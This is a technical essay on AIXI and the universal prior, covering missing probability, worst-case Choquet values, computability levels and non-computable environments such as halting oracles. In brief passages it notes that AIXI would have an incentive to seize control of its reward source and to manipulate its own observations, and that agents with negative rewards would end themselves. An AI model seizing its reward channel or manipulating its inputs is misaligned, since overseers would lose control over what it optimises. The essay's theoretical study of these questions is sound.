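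Christiano doubts that finite gambles are enough. If a child may face infinitely many possible decisions, a parent's choice of how to raise the child has infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent with the universal prior can't restrict itself to finite gambles in any case, since it gives positive probability to infinitely many hypotheses.

The agent could ignore all but the most probable hypotheses, but that wouldn't be enough if hypotheses can involve chance. The St Petersburg game has a very short program, and its expected payoff is infinite even if it is the only hypothesis left. The agent would also have to ignore improbable outcomes within each hypothesis. It would then violate dominance in finite cases, because a hundred outcomes that are each too improbable to count may together be quite likely.

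One could also give up dominance for infinite mixtures and treat any two options with infinite expected utility as incomparable. The agent would then have no preference for an extra $1 in every possible world. Under the universal prior, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined by de Blanc's theorem, so the agent would have no basis for any choice. When he wrote the post, Christiano thought that anyone committed to unbounded utility should stop representing uncertainty with probabilities and compare uncertain situations directly, but he did not explain how to make those comparisons.

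Giving up the Archimedean axiom is more useful. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy their principle for infinite mixtures exactly when a sequence of bounded utilities can represent them. The agent compares expected values for the first utility and uses each later one only to break ties left by those before it. A trip to the aquarium can therefore be infinitely better than a trip to the park, meaning that any chance of the aquarium, however small, is better than a certain trip to the park. Each utility is bounded, so all the expected values exist under the universal prior too. But this doesn't help Methuselah, whose extra years are never infinitely better than a dollar and yet increase in value without limit.

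## Utility when a hypothesis stops predicting

A bounded utility function keeps expected values finite under the universal prior but does not fully determine them. Some hypotheses in the prior stop producing observations after finitely many steps, so the probabilities of a history's continuations can add up to less than 1. The agent must assign a utility to the missing probability, and this choice can change which action is best.

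### Why the prior includes programs that stop

Leaving out the hypotheses that stop would avoid the problem, but no program can list the ones that remain. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose a program could list every computable hypothesis that assigns complete probabilities to sequences of bits. We could then mix these hypotheses with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and compute the mixture's probabilities to any precision. This would let us compute a sequence by always adding a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 0.6. The mixture's probability for the first n bits would then be at most 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. But since the sequence is computable, some hypothesis on the list predicts it with certainty. If that hypothesis has weight w, the mixture gives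 every prefix a probability of at least w, which contradicts the shrinking bound.

Solomonoff's method avoids this argument by including all programs, even those that stop producing output. For example, one program prints a 1, then runs another program q, and prints more 1s only after q halts. If q never halts, the output ends after a single 1. No general method can identify such programs in advance, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

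Suppose two hypotheses each have weight 1/2. One prints 1000…, and the other prints a single 1 and then nothing. The mixture gives probability 1 to the prefix 1, probability 1/2 to 10 and probability 0 to 11, so half of the probability is missing after the first symbol.

The two obvious repairs both make the prior harder to compute. One is to remove the contribution of every program whose output ends. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows that for some universal machines the result is not even limit-computable. The other, which Solomonoff proposed, is to *normalise* the prior by scaling up the probabilities of the next symbols to sum to 1. The normalised prior is limit-computable but no longer lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable prior would not mix all limit-computable probability distributions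 instead. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class of hypotheses that contains its own mixture.

### Ending or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to interpret the missing probability. The first is to take the hypotheses literally, so the missing probability is the chance that the history ends. They prove that every semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together. In the example above, the finite history "1" has probability 1/2 and the infinite history 1000… has probability 1/2. A utility function must then assign values to both finite and infinite histories, and expected utility is an ordinary average.

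On the second interpretation, the history continues but the hypothesis makes no further predictions. The missing probability after a prefix belongs to the continuations of that prefix, and the agent has no information about how to divide it among them. Its beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability. Theorists of imprecise probability call such a set a *credal set*. A common decision rule is to value each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set.

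The two interpretations can give different expected utilities even for very simple goals. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if nobody ever presses a dangerous button and −10 if somebody does. Its only hypothesis predicts three days without a press, and then either stops predicting or predicts no press forever, with probability 1/2 each. If stopping means that the history ends, nobody ever presses the button and the expected utility is 10. If stopping means that the agent doesn't know what happens next, somebody might press the button on day 4, and the worst-case expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

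The first interpretation is more common, and researchers often describe the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. A program may stop after any prefix that is easy to describe, including prefixes unrelated to danger to the agent. A hypothesis can also represent the destruction of the agent's hardware as an endless series of blank observations, without any missing probability. Sterkenburg makes a similar objection about the end of the universe. Sequences of symbols are supposed to be able to encode anything, so a hypothesis that predicts the end of the universe could encode it in the sequence.

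### The Choquet integral

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst case with an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility function u that is never negative, and a semimeasure ν, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the guaranteed probability that utility is at least b. The missing probability after a prefix counts towards this guarantee only if every continuation of the prefix has utility at least b. If no probability is missing, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

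For example, suppose a binary sequence has probability 1/4 of starting with 0 and probability 1/4 of starting with 1, and the remaining 1/2 is missing before the first symbol. Let utility be 2 if the sequence starts with 0 and 6 if it starts with 1. Utility is always at least 2, so the guaranteed probability is 1 for b up to 2. For b between 2 and 6, it is only 1/4, because the missing half might belong to sequences that start with 0. The integral is therefore 2 × 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 3.

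Giving the missing half to the worse outcome yields the same result, since ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3. Giving it to the better outcome would yield 5, and normalising would yield 4. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in the 1990s that the Choquet integral equals the minimum over the credal set for a broad class of set functions that includes these semimeasures.

It can also be written as an ordinary average over finite and infinite histories, in which each finite history gets the utility of its worst possible continuation. This makes it easier to calculate in environments with many steps.

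### A risky and a safe policy

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2; otherwise the agent gets no reward or observation and the interaction stops. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the weights add up to 1.

Always taking action 1 yields a reward of 1 at every step and is worth 1. If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping means the end of the history, this policy is worth the sum of 2 × 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ over all t, which is 2/3, so always taking action 1 is better.

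On the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation depends on which rewards are possible. Suppose they are only 1 and 2. The risky policy receives exactly n rewards with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and in the worst case every later reward is 1. The first n rewards contribute 2 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) and the later ones contribute 2⁻ⁿ, which makes 2 − 2⁻ⁿ in total. The average over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 3/2 + ⅛ × 7/4 + … = 4/3.

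The risky policy is now better. Wyeth and Hutter mention only that the Choquet integral exceeds 2/3 here, but their formula gives this value, which reverses the ranking. The ranking changes because the agent treats the loss of its predictions as no worse than receiving 1 at every step, which is all the safe policy offers, so action 2 carries no real risk.

If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives no further reward, and the risky policy's value is again 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that if the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, the Choquet integral equals the standard value of a policy, which counts rewards received before the history ends. Researchers who use rewards between 0 and 1 can therefore accept either interpretation without changing the agent's choices.

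The agreement makes it easy to miss how much the worst case depends on rewards that the agent may never receive. The safe policy is worth 1 whatever the lowest possible reward m is, because its probabilities are complete. The risky policy is worth ⅔ × (1 + m), so it beats the safe policy whenever m is above 1/2. If m were −100, the risky policy would be worth −66, even if this environment never gave that reward.

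### How the sign of the rewards changes the agent's choices

Martin, Everitt and Hutter study the first interpretation in detail in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They prove that, for an agent that maximises the standard value, missing probability has the same effect as a chance of entering a permanent state with reward 0. The designer does not have to specify this reward, because a history that has ended adds nothing further to the sum.

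An ending is therefore the worst possible outcome if all other rewards are positive, and the best if they are all negative. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end the history immediately. If all rewards are negative, the agent always takes an action that is certain to end the history immediately, provided one is available.

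In ordinary reinforcement learning with an endless future, adding the same number to every reward does not affect which policy is best. It does here, because the addition is worth more in a long history than in a short one. The perilous environment shows the effect if we subtract a constant from both of its rewards:

| Possible rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, if the history ends | Risky policy, worst case |
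|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

If stopping ends the history, lowering the rewards by more than 1/2 makes the risky policy better. In the last row it is much better because an early end prevents further losses. On the worst-case interpretation, every value falls by the amount we subtract, so the ranking never changes. This is an advantage of the Choquet integral for a designer who regards the zero point of the rewards as arbitrary. A designer who prefers to treat stopping as the end of the history can add an explicit end state and choose its reward.

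Martin and colleagues suggest that the dependence on sign might serve as a safety mechanism. Once an agent with negative rewards became capable of terminating itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself further. They present the idea tentatively because such an agent would itself be dangerous and its designers would have to give it a safe way to stop.

### Survival as evidence of safety

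An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate the chance of an ending from experience, but it never observes an ending. A risky hypothesis might give each step a 10 per cent chance of ending the history, while a safe one makes the same predictions except that the history never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9. After 44 steps, those odds have fallen by a factor of about 100, even if the risky hypothesis is true.

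Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise, whatever the agent observes. They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of an ending tends to zero along the history it experiences, if the environment and its normalised version are computable. This limit applies only if the agent survives forever, which has probability zero when the risk is a constant 10 per cent. But the agent's estimate falls below the true risk long before the limit. Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, since the agent can only learn from histories in which it has survived.

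The estimate need not fall for actions the agent avoids. Suppose one action is always safe and another is like jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the risky and safe hypotheses make the same predictions about everything it sees, so their relative odds stay the same. AIXI may therefore become certain that it will survive while still believing that jumping would end the history.

The missing probability for the next step shrinks towards zero along the path the agent follows, so the two interpretations give increasingly similar values for familiar actions. They can still disagree about an untried action after thousands of steps, and that may be where the decision matters most.

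### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The set of distributions also contains the best case, in which every missing reward in the perilous environment is 2 and the risky policy is worth 2. Normalising the environment gives the same result, because it removes the chance of stopping. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation as an alternative to assuming the worst case.

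One argument for some pessimism is that an agent cannot steer events it cannot predict, so the unpredicted part of the future will probably be worse than the outcomes the agent can deliberately bring about. However, this is a reason to expect an ordinary outcome, which may be far better than the worst one.

The other, mathematical argument is that worst-case values are easier to approximate than values in which finite histories have arbitrary utilities. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth calls this one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural, but says its implications need further study. He also describes the paper as an early conference version without complete proofs, and says a fuller journal version should follow. Ease of approximation is a weak reason to adopt a decision rule, because it doesn't bear on what the agent should want.

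Work in 2026 has not settled the question. Sterkenburg reviews existing interpretations of missing probability, including Wyeth and Hutter's, and is not convinced that missing probability needs an interpretation beyond its formal role. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) plans with lower expectations over sets of models, but those sets represent uncertainty about the environment and do not come from programs that stop.

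### Replacing rewards with a utility function

AIXI maximises a reward that it observes, so it would have an incentive to take control of the source of that reward. Alex Mennen raised this problem in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, and discussed an earlier proposal that replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function on the sequence of actions and observations. He objected that such an agent could still manipulate its own observations, because its utility depends only on its actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter establish when such an agent is well defined, but their version is open to the same objection, since its utility function also applies to histories.

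On the first interpretation, an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous over finite and infinite histories together. Finite histories that agree with an endless history for long enough must then have utilities close to that of the endless one. This excludes a fixed penalty for ending. If an agent loses 5 units of utility whenever the history ends, a history that ends after a million steps has 5 less utility than an endless history that matches it up to that point. A penalty of 5 × 0.99ᵗ for ending at step t is allowed. The worst-case version needs continuity only over infinite histories, because it derives the utilities of finite histories from their continuations.

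Wyeth and Hutter also prove that some values can be approximated from below when the utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative. If the probabilities that a policy produces in an environment are lower semicomputable, so is the policy's worst-case value. The highest value that any policy can achieve in a lower semicomputable environment is also lower semicomputable.

To see why, suppose the agent considers only prefixes of length n and gives each one the lowest utility among its continuations. A program can approximate both these minimums and the guaranteed probabilities from below. Longer prefixes can only raise the minimums. Every estimate therefore moves upwards, and so does the total.

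This fails if we can assign any utility to a finite history. Suppose utility is 1 if the history ends immediately after a prefix x, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability missing after x, which is the probability of x minus the total probability of its one-step continuations. A program can approximate each of these probabilities from below, but the difference between the approximations may rise or fall as they improve. Negative rewards cause a similar problem under the first interpretation, because ending is then better than the worst continuation.

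The practical gain from lower semicomputability is modest. Once the agent updates on a history, its values are ratios of increasing estimates, which are generally only limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that limit-computability is enough to obtain a nearly optimal policy. Lower semicomputability is more useful for proving that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges to the ideal agent.

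### Levels of uncomputability

The definition of AIXI's value affects how hard it is to compute. Hutter's original definition, the *iterative* value, includes rewards only from histories that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which this leads to a bad choice. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the history. The other gives a tiny reward, and the history then continues forever with no further rewards. An agent using the iterative value takes the tiny reward because the reward of 1 is not counted. The *recursive* value, the standard one used above, includes all rewards received before a history ends, so an agent using it takes the first action.

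The recursive value is also easier to approximate. With non-negative rewards, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so all the estimates in the calculation rise before the agent divides by the probability of the history so far. The iterative value requires the probability that a history will never end. That probability falls as the agent looks further ahead, but the estimate of it at any fixed distance rises with more computation, so the agent cannot approximate the iterative value from only above or only below.

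Leike and Hutter place the agents in a hierarchy of uncomputable problems. The level above limit-computable contains problems that a program with a halting oracle can solve in the limit. The next level adds a stronger oracle, which decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt. The table lists the levels they prove sufficient for an agent with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon.

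| Agent | Optimal policy | Nearly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with recursive value | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with iterative value | Limit-computable with the stronger oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

In each row, accepting a nearly optimal policy lowers the difficulty by one level. To find an exact optimum, the agent must recognise ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may overtake each other infinitely often, so a program that always chooses the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one.

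Leike and Hutter construct environments that show how hard it can be to recognise a tie. In a simplified version of one, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a test. The test selects a whole number i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, runs program n on input i, and pays 1 if the program halts; otherwise the agent never receives another observation. The two options are equally good exactly when program n halts on every input. If the agent always breaks ties in favour of the test, its choice reveals whether this condition holds, which no limit-computable method can determine for every n. The difficulty comes from the tie-breaking rule, since an agent that always takes the certain reward is also optimal and its policy is trivial to compute.

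A nearly optimal agent can keep its current action until the estimate for another action is higher by a fixed margin. Since the estimates converge, the agent switches only finitely often, and the action it settles on is worse than the best by at most the margin. It can use a smaller margin at each later step so that the losses add up to no more than ε. Leike and Hutter show that the margin can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent's long-run loss can also approach zero.

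This method isn't enough for the iterative value. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even a nearly optimal policy is not limit-computable. They write in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the lower bound they list for the recursive value shows only that, for some universal machines, an optimal policy can solve the halting problem. A limit-computable policy can do that too, so this bound doesn't rule out approximating exact AIXI. Their general method for finding an exact optimum needs a halting oracle, but the listed bounds don't show that every method does. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) finds the same pair of upper bounds for agents that seek information instead of reward over a finite horizon.

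A nearly optimal AIXI can still be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter design a universal machine whose prior gives a large weight to an environment with two actions. One gives a certain reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 if a particular program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The actions differ in value by at least 1/8 whichever is better, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimal value has to choose correctly, and its choices therefore solve the halting problem.

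Sterkenburg points out that even with a limit-computable prediction method, someone has to decide when to use the current approximation. If a program decides, the resulting predictor is computable, so by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences that it never learns to predict. AIXI has the same problem, because with Leike and Hutter's universal machine, any agent that uses a computable rule to stop calculating will, after some histories, choose an action that is not nearly optimal.

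## What a non-computable environment is and how well it can be predicted

The universal prior covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Among environments that never stop, these are exactly the computable ones. In such an environment the probabilities of all n-day histories add up to 1, so a program that approximates them from below also gets an upper bound on each, which is 1 minus the sum of its current estimates for the others. It can wait until the two bounds are close together and then output the probability. An environment that runs forever and has uncomputable probabilities is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses, although AIXI may still predict much of what it observes there.

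### Four kinds of environment

A fair coin is a computable environment, since a program can calculate that every sequence of n tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ. But the infinite sequence of results is, with probability 1, not computable, because there are only countably many programs and any particular infinite sequence has probability zero. No predictor can do better on average than to give each result a probability of one half, and the universal prior's predictions converge to that probability.

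A different environment shows the agent a fixed sequence that no program prints. For example, it might reveal on day t whether program t halts. Each observation has probability 0 or 1, but computing these probabilities would solve the halting problem. An agent may be unable to distinguish a non-computable sequence from fair coin tosses. For example, the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a random program halts, pass every statistical test for fair coin tosses that a program can carry out.

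A box that answers halting questions is also non-computable, but the agent chooses which questions to ask. The agent can also check some of the answers by running the programs.

The last case is a world that contains another agent as powerful as the first. If both agents are ordinary programs, this world is computable. But an agent that uses the universal prior is not a program, so a world with a second one is generally non-computable, and each agent then lacks a correct hypothesis about the other.

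### What physics offers

Some physical processes are like the coin. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many measurements, and in the standard examples a program can compute those probabilities. Nobody has found a process that is known to be non-computable. Sterkenburg says the claim that nature is computable, sometimes called the physical Church–Turing thesis, is hard to evaluate. He also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

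The best-known mathematical evidence against the thesis is Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards's 1981 proof that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can have a computable starting condition and an uncomputable solution.

A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance r from the centre. If waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the height at the centre at time 1 is f(1) + f′(1), where f′ is the slope. Let f be a sum of ripples near r = 1, one for each program n that halts. If program n halts after s steps, its ripple has height at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ˢ⁾, but is narrow enough to have slope 2⁻ⁿ at r = 1, where its height is 0. A program can compute f, because the ripples for programs that halt after more than T steps add up to less than 2⁻ᵀ. But f(1) is 0 and f′(1) is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all programs that halt, which is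 Specker's uncomputable number S, so the wave's height at the centre at time 1 is S.

This is weak evidence that anyone could build a halting box. Someone who shapes the wave to within 2⁻ᵀ can leave out every program that runs for more than T steps, and a program could calculate the result. The ripples would also soon have to be smaller than atoms, and the wave equation does not describe real matter at that scale. The uncomputability comes from the initial slope, which no program can compute in this example. If the initial height and slope are both computable, so is the height at the centre. The theorem shows that a standard equation of physics does not by itself guarantee computability.

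### A bound that holds for every sequence

The universal prior has one guarantee that holds whatever kind of environment produces the observations. It concerns *log loss*, a standard measure of how bad a prediction was. If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that then appears, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits.

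The losses on successive symbols add up to log₂(1/P), where P is the probability that the predictor gave in advance to the whole observed sequence. This is because the probabilities of the individual symbols multiply to P.

Now compare the universal prior with any computable predictor whose shortest program has K bits. The predictor is one of the hypotheses in the mixture and has weight 2⁻ᴷ. The mixture therefore gives every finite sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the predictor gives it. Taking logarithms,

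total loss of the universal prior ≤ total loss of the predictor + K.

Suppose a weather-forecasting program is 10,000 bits long. After a million binary forecasts, the universal prior's average loss can exceed the program's by at most 0.01 bits per forecast, whatever the weather has been. If the program predicts perfectly, the prior gives the correct outcome a probability of one half or less in at most 10,000 forecasts, because each such forecast adds at least one bit to its loss.

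Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on this bound in a 2009 discussion with Abram Demski and the cryptographer Wei Dai. Dai and Demski had objected that the universal prior assumes a computable universe. Yudkowsky answered that the prior is meant to predict the universe as well as any computable method, including one that reasons about uncomputable physics. A human physicist whose reasoning is computable therefore can't beat the prior by more than a constant.

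Demski replied that the argument doesn't single out the universal prior, since some other uncomputable priors meet the same standard. Sterkenburg gives the simplest example, a mixture of all and only the computable probability distributions. This mixture has no missing probability and satisfies the same kind of bound. It is also uncomputable, but anyone who no longer requires computability has no obvious reason to prefer the universal prior.

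The bound also does not guarantee that the prior's predictions approach those of every good predictor. Sterkenburg notes that two versions of the universal prior, each at most a constant behind the other, can keep making different predictions on some sequences, although the differences have to balance out in the total.

### Halting answers and Chaitin's bits

A sequence can be uncomputable and still be easy to predict most of the time. In the halting sequence, the t-th bit is 1 if program t halts and 0 if it does not. A program can reproduce the first n bits from only n and the number of 1s among them. If 400,000 of the first million programs halt, it can run all million in parallel until 400,000 have stopped, and the others will never halt. Each of the two numbers takes about log₂ n bits, so the first n bits of the sequence can be described in about 2 log₂ n bits, plus a fixed program and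 a few bits to mark where the numbers end.

This limits the universal prior's loss. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) lists the standard result that the prior gives any finite string at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K here is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The total loss on the first million halting answers is therefore at most about 40 bits plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the prior gives the right answer a probability of one half or less for at most about 40 of these answers.

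Different programs make these predictions at different stages. A program that contains the right count for the first thousand answers has no information about the next thousand, so the prior has to shift its weight to other programs. The total loss grows very slowly but without limit, because it can stay below a fixed bound only if the sequence is computable.

The digits of Ω are as hard to predict as coin tosses. As with Specker's number, if we knew the first n digits, we could add up the weights of halting programs until the total reached them, and so learn which programs of up to n bits halt. We could then list everything these programs print and write down a string that isn't on the list. A program much shorter than n bits therefore can't print the first n digits of Ω, because a slightly longer program, still no more than n bits, could use it to print that string.

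The universal prior predicts such a sequence about as well as guessing does. Its total loss on the first n bits is at least n minus a constant, by a theorem of Leonid Levin, and at most n plus a constant, because a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each bit loses exactly n bits.

| Sequence | Total loss after 1,000 bits | Total loss after 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | constant | constant |
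| Halting answers | at most about 20 + constant | at most about 40 + constant |
| Digits of Ω | 1,000 ± constant | 1,000,000 ± constant |

The two uncomputable sequences contain the same information at different densities. The first 20 digits of Ω determine the halting answers for all programs of up to 20 bits, of which there may be hundreds of thousands. The list of halting answers spreads this information over so many more entries that most of them can be predicted from the others.

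### A computable pattern among unpredictable symbols

Many environments are partly regular. Lattimore and colleagues consider a sequence in which the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary but each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, a pattern that is easy to spot. They compare this to learning to recognise handwritten characters, where the images may follow no computable distribution but the correct label for each image follows a fairly simple rule.

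The bound on total loss does not settle whether the universal prior learns such a pattern. We can compare the prior with a program that assigns probability one half to each odd bit and predicts that each even bit will copy the one before it. If the odd bits are the digits of Ω, both predictors must lose about one bit on each of them, so the prior can lose only a constant amount in total on the even bits. If the odd bits are instead the halting answers, the program still loses one bit on each but the prior loses very little, so the bound would allow the prior to lose almost one bit on every even bit. Lattimore and colleagues say that experts had failed to answer the general question for six years.

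Whether the prior learns to predict the predictable bits of a sequence depends on whether we normalise the prior to remove its missing probability. Suppose a computable rule either predicts the next bit or abstains after each finite sequence. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on some infinite sequence and all of them are correct, then the normalised prior's probability for those bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

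In the proof, a program that violates the pattern can be treated as one that prints the string up to and including the first wrong bit, then stops. The prior's weight for an erroneous continuation is therefore at most a constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints exactly that string. Correcting the last bit changes K by at most a constant. Lattimore and colleagues then use a result that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had communicated to them privately. As n grows, the weight of programs that print exactly the first n bits of a sequence and stop becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with those bits. The weight of the erroneous continuations therefore becomes negligible too.

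Without normalisation the result fails even for the copying pattern. Lattimore and colleagues construct a string after which almost all the probability is missing. For a fixed n, their procedure approximates the prior from below. Whenever the estimated probability of the string followed by one bit exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the procedure adds the other bit. Each addition rules out a continuation with probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so the process must stop, and then both continuations have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the string has probability at least about 1/n², because the procedure depends only on n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to specify. For n = 50, and ignoring constants, the chance of any further symbol after this string is less than one in a hundred billion.

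Joining such strings and doubling every bit gives a sequence that follows the copying pattern, but on which the plain prior's probability for the even bits does not tend to 1. The prior assigns the missing probability to neither bit. Its probability for the correct bit stays above some positive constant, so an agent that guesses the more probable bit will eventually be right every time. An agent that uses the probabilities to calculate expected utilities has a more serious problem, because it has to decide what utility to give the missing probability. The conditional probabilities are limit-computable with or without normalisation, so normalising does not make prediction harder in this respect.

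The theorem covers only patterns that determine a bit exactly, not those that make it more likely, and it doesn't establish how quickly the prior learns. The rule must also give an output at every point of the sequence, even if only to abstain. Lattimore and colleagues mention a rule that runs program t and predicts a 1 if it halts, but never returns an answer if it doesn't. This rule is never wrong about the halting answers, but they suspect that the theorem does not extend to such rules.

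### The halting box

Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?*, describes a case in which an AI using the universal prior seems to reason worse than people do. Aliens offer to sell humanity black boxes that answer one halting question an hour, and give away one as a sample. Scientists test it in every way they can and find no errors. Many people are ready to believe the aliens, but the AI, which protects the Earth from fraud, has a prior that assigns zero probability to such boxes. It therefore attributes every correct answer to chance and forbids the sale. Dai concludes that the universal prior does not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction.

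Dai is right that no hypothesis in the prior predicts that the box will answer every possible question correctly. But the AI in the story would not treat the answers as luck when making predictions. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post about the same puzzles, points out that a predictor can use the answers as data. If the box answers that a program never halts, the predictor expects it not to halt in any test. If the box answers that the program does halt, the predictor gives it a small chance of halting at each step. This strategy is computable, so the universal prior contains it.

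The theorem about selected bits makes this more precise. Suppose the agent's history consists of questions, answers and the results of test runs. The rule "if the box answered 'never halts', the next test run will not halt" is computable and makes no other predictions. If the box is genuine and the tests continue forever, the probability that the normalised prior assigns to these results tends to 1. The agent expects only that no test will expose the box, but its predictions about the tests match those of a person who says the box is always right.

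How well the agent can predict the answers themselves depends on its questions. If it asks about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, the answers are the halting answers above, and its total prediction loss grows only logarithmically. But it can also write a program that adds up the weights of halping programs and stops if the total exceeds 1/2. Asking whether this program halts reveals the first binary digit of Ω. The next question replaces 1/2 with 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and each later question halves the remaining interval again. Each of these answers adds about one bit of loss, although they come from the same box.

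*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* replaces the box with a sheet of paper that supposedly shows the first thousand digits of Ω. People verify the first few digits, and later generations verify more. The post claims that the universal prior would give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being correct, however many digits people had verified. This holds when the agent first reads the digits but not when it checks them, because by then the sheet is part of its history and "the verified digits match the sheet" is a computable pattern. If this hypothesis takes 30 more bits to specify than independent coin tosses, the two are equally probable after 30 matches, and after 40 it is about a thousand times as probable.

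An agent could represent the hypothesis that the box is genuine if it had a stronger prior, such as a mixture of all environments that a program with a halting oracle can compute. Dai objects that the same problem recurs, because the new prior gives no weight to a box that solves the halting problem for programs with that oracle. He also considers a prior based on the shortest description of an object in the language of set theory. This prior excludes a device that determines the truth of every statement in that language, because a theorem of Alfred Tarski shows that the language cannot define its own truths.

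*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a more general argument. For any probability distribution P on whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. (Dai uses a far smaller threshold.) If P has a short definition, we can describe x this way in far fewer than 1,000 bits. A prior that favours everything with a short description should therefore give x a higher probability than P does, so P isn't such a prior. The same argument applies to any other distribution we can define.

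One commenter on the later post replies that a description counts only if a program can use it to find x. Dai answers that if physics is uncomputable, somebody might be able to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Another commenter accepts that every prior we can define has this weakness, and sees no better option than treating a sequence built to exploit it as random. This seems right for prediction. Dai's argument shows that no prior covers everything we can describe, but it doesn't identify a better prior for an agent that has to choose one.

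### Putnam's argument against computable predictors

A computable agent cannot use the universal prior itself, and a version of Putnam's argument shows that it must lose the guarantee. As before, we build a sequence by always adding the bit that the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if the two are equally likely. (If the two probabilities are too close for a program to tell which is larger, either bit will do.)

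For a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each bit, this produces an endless string of 0s. Laplace's rule of succession is a more sophisticated predictor. After k 1s in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1, and the probability returns to 1/2. The result is 0101…, on which Laplace's rule loses at least one bit at every step, although a very short program predicts the sequence perfectly.

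The sequence is always computable, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. The predictor can therefore fail even in a computable environment. Putnam required a universal method of induction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. The argument shows that no method meets both conditions.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways to understand the first condition. A predictor is *reliable* if its probabilities approach the true ones whenever a computable process generates the data, which is an assumption about nature. A predictor is *optimal* if it does about as well as any predictor that somebody could use, whatever nature is like. He compares optimality to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that we cannot prove induction will succeed, but may be able to prove that it succeeds if any method does.

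Optimality is consistent with the bound on log loss, but it makes the second condition harder to drop. The prior was compared only with computable predictors because nobody can use any others. But the universal prior is not computable, so by that standard nobody can use it either.

Solomonoff and Levin's approach appears to avoid this conflict by requiring only lower semicomputability. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a mixture of all its members, so the mixture is compared only with members of its own class. Sterkenburg objects that prediction requires conditional probabilities, which are not lower semicomputable.

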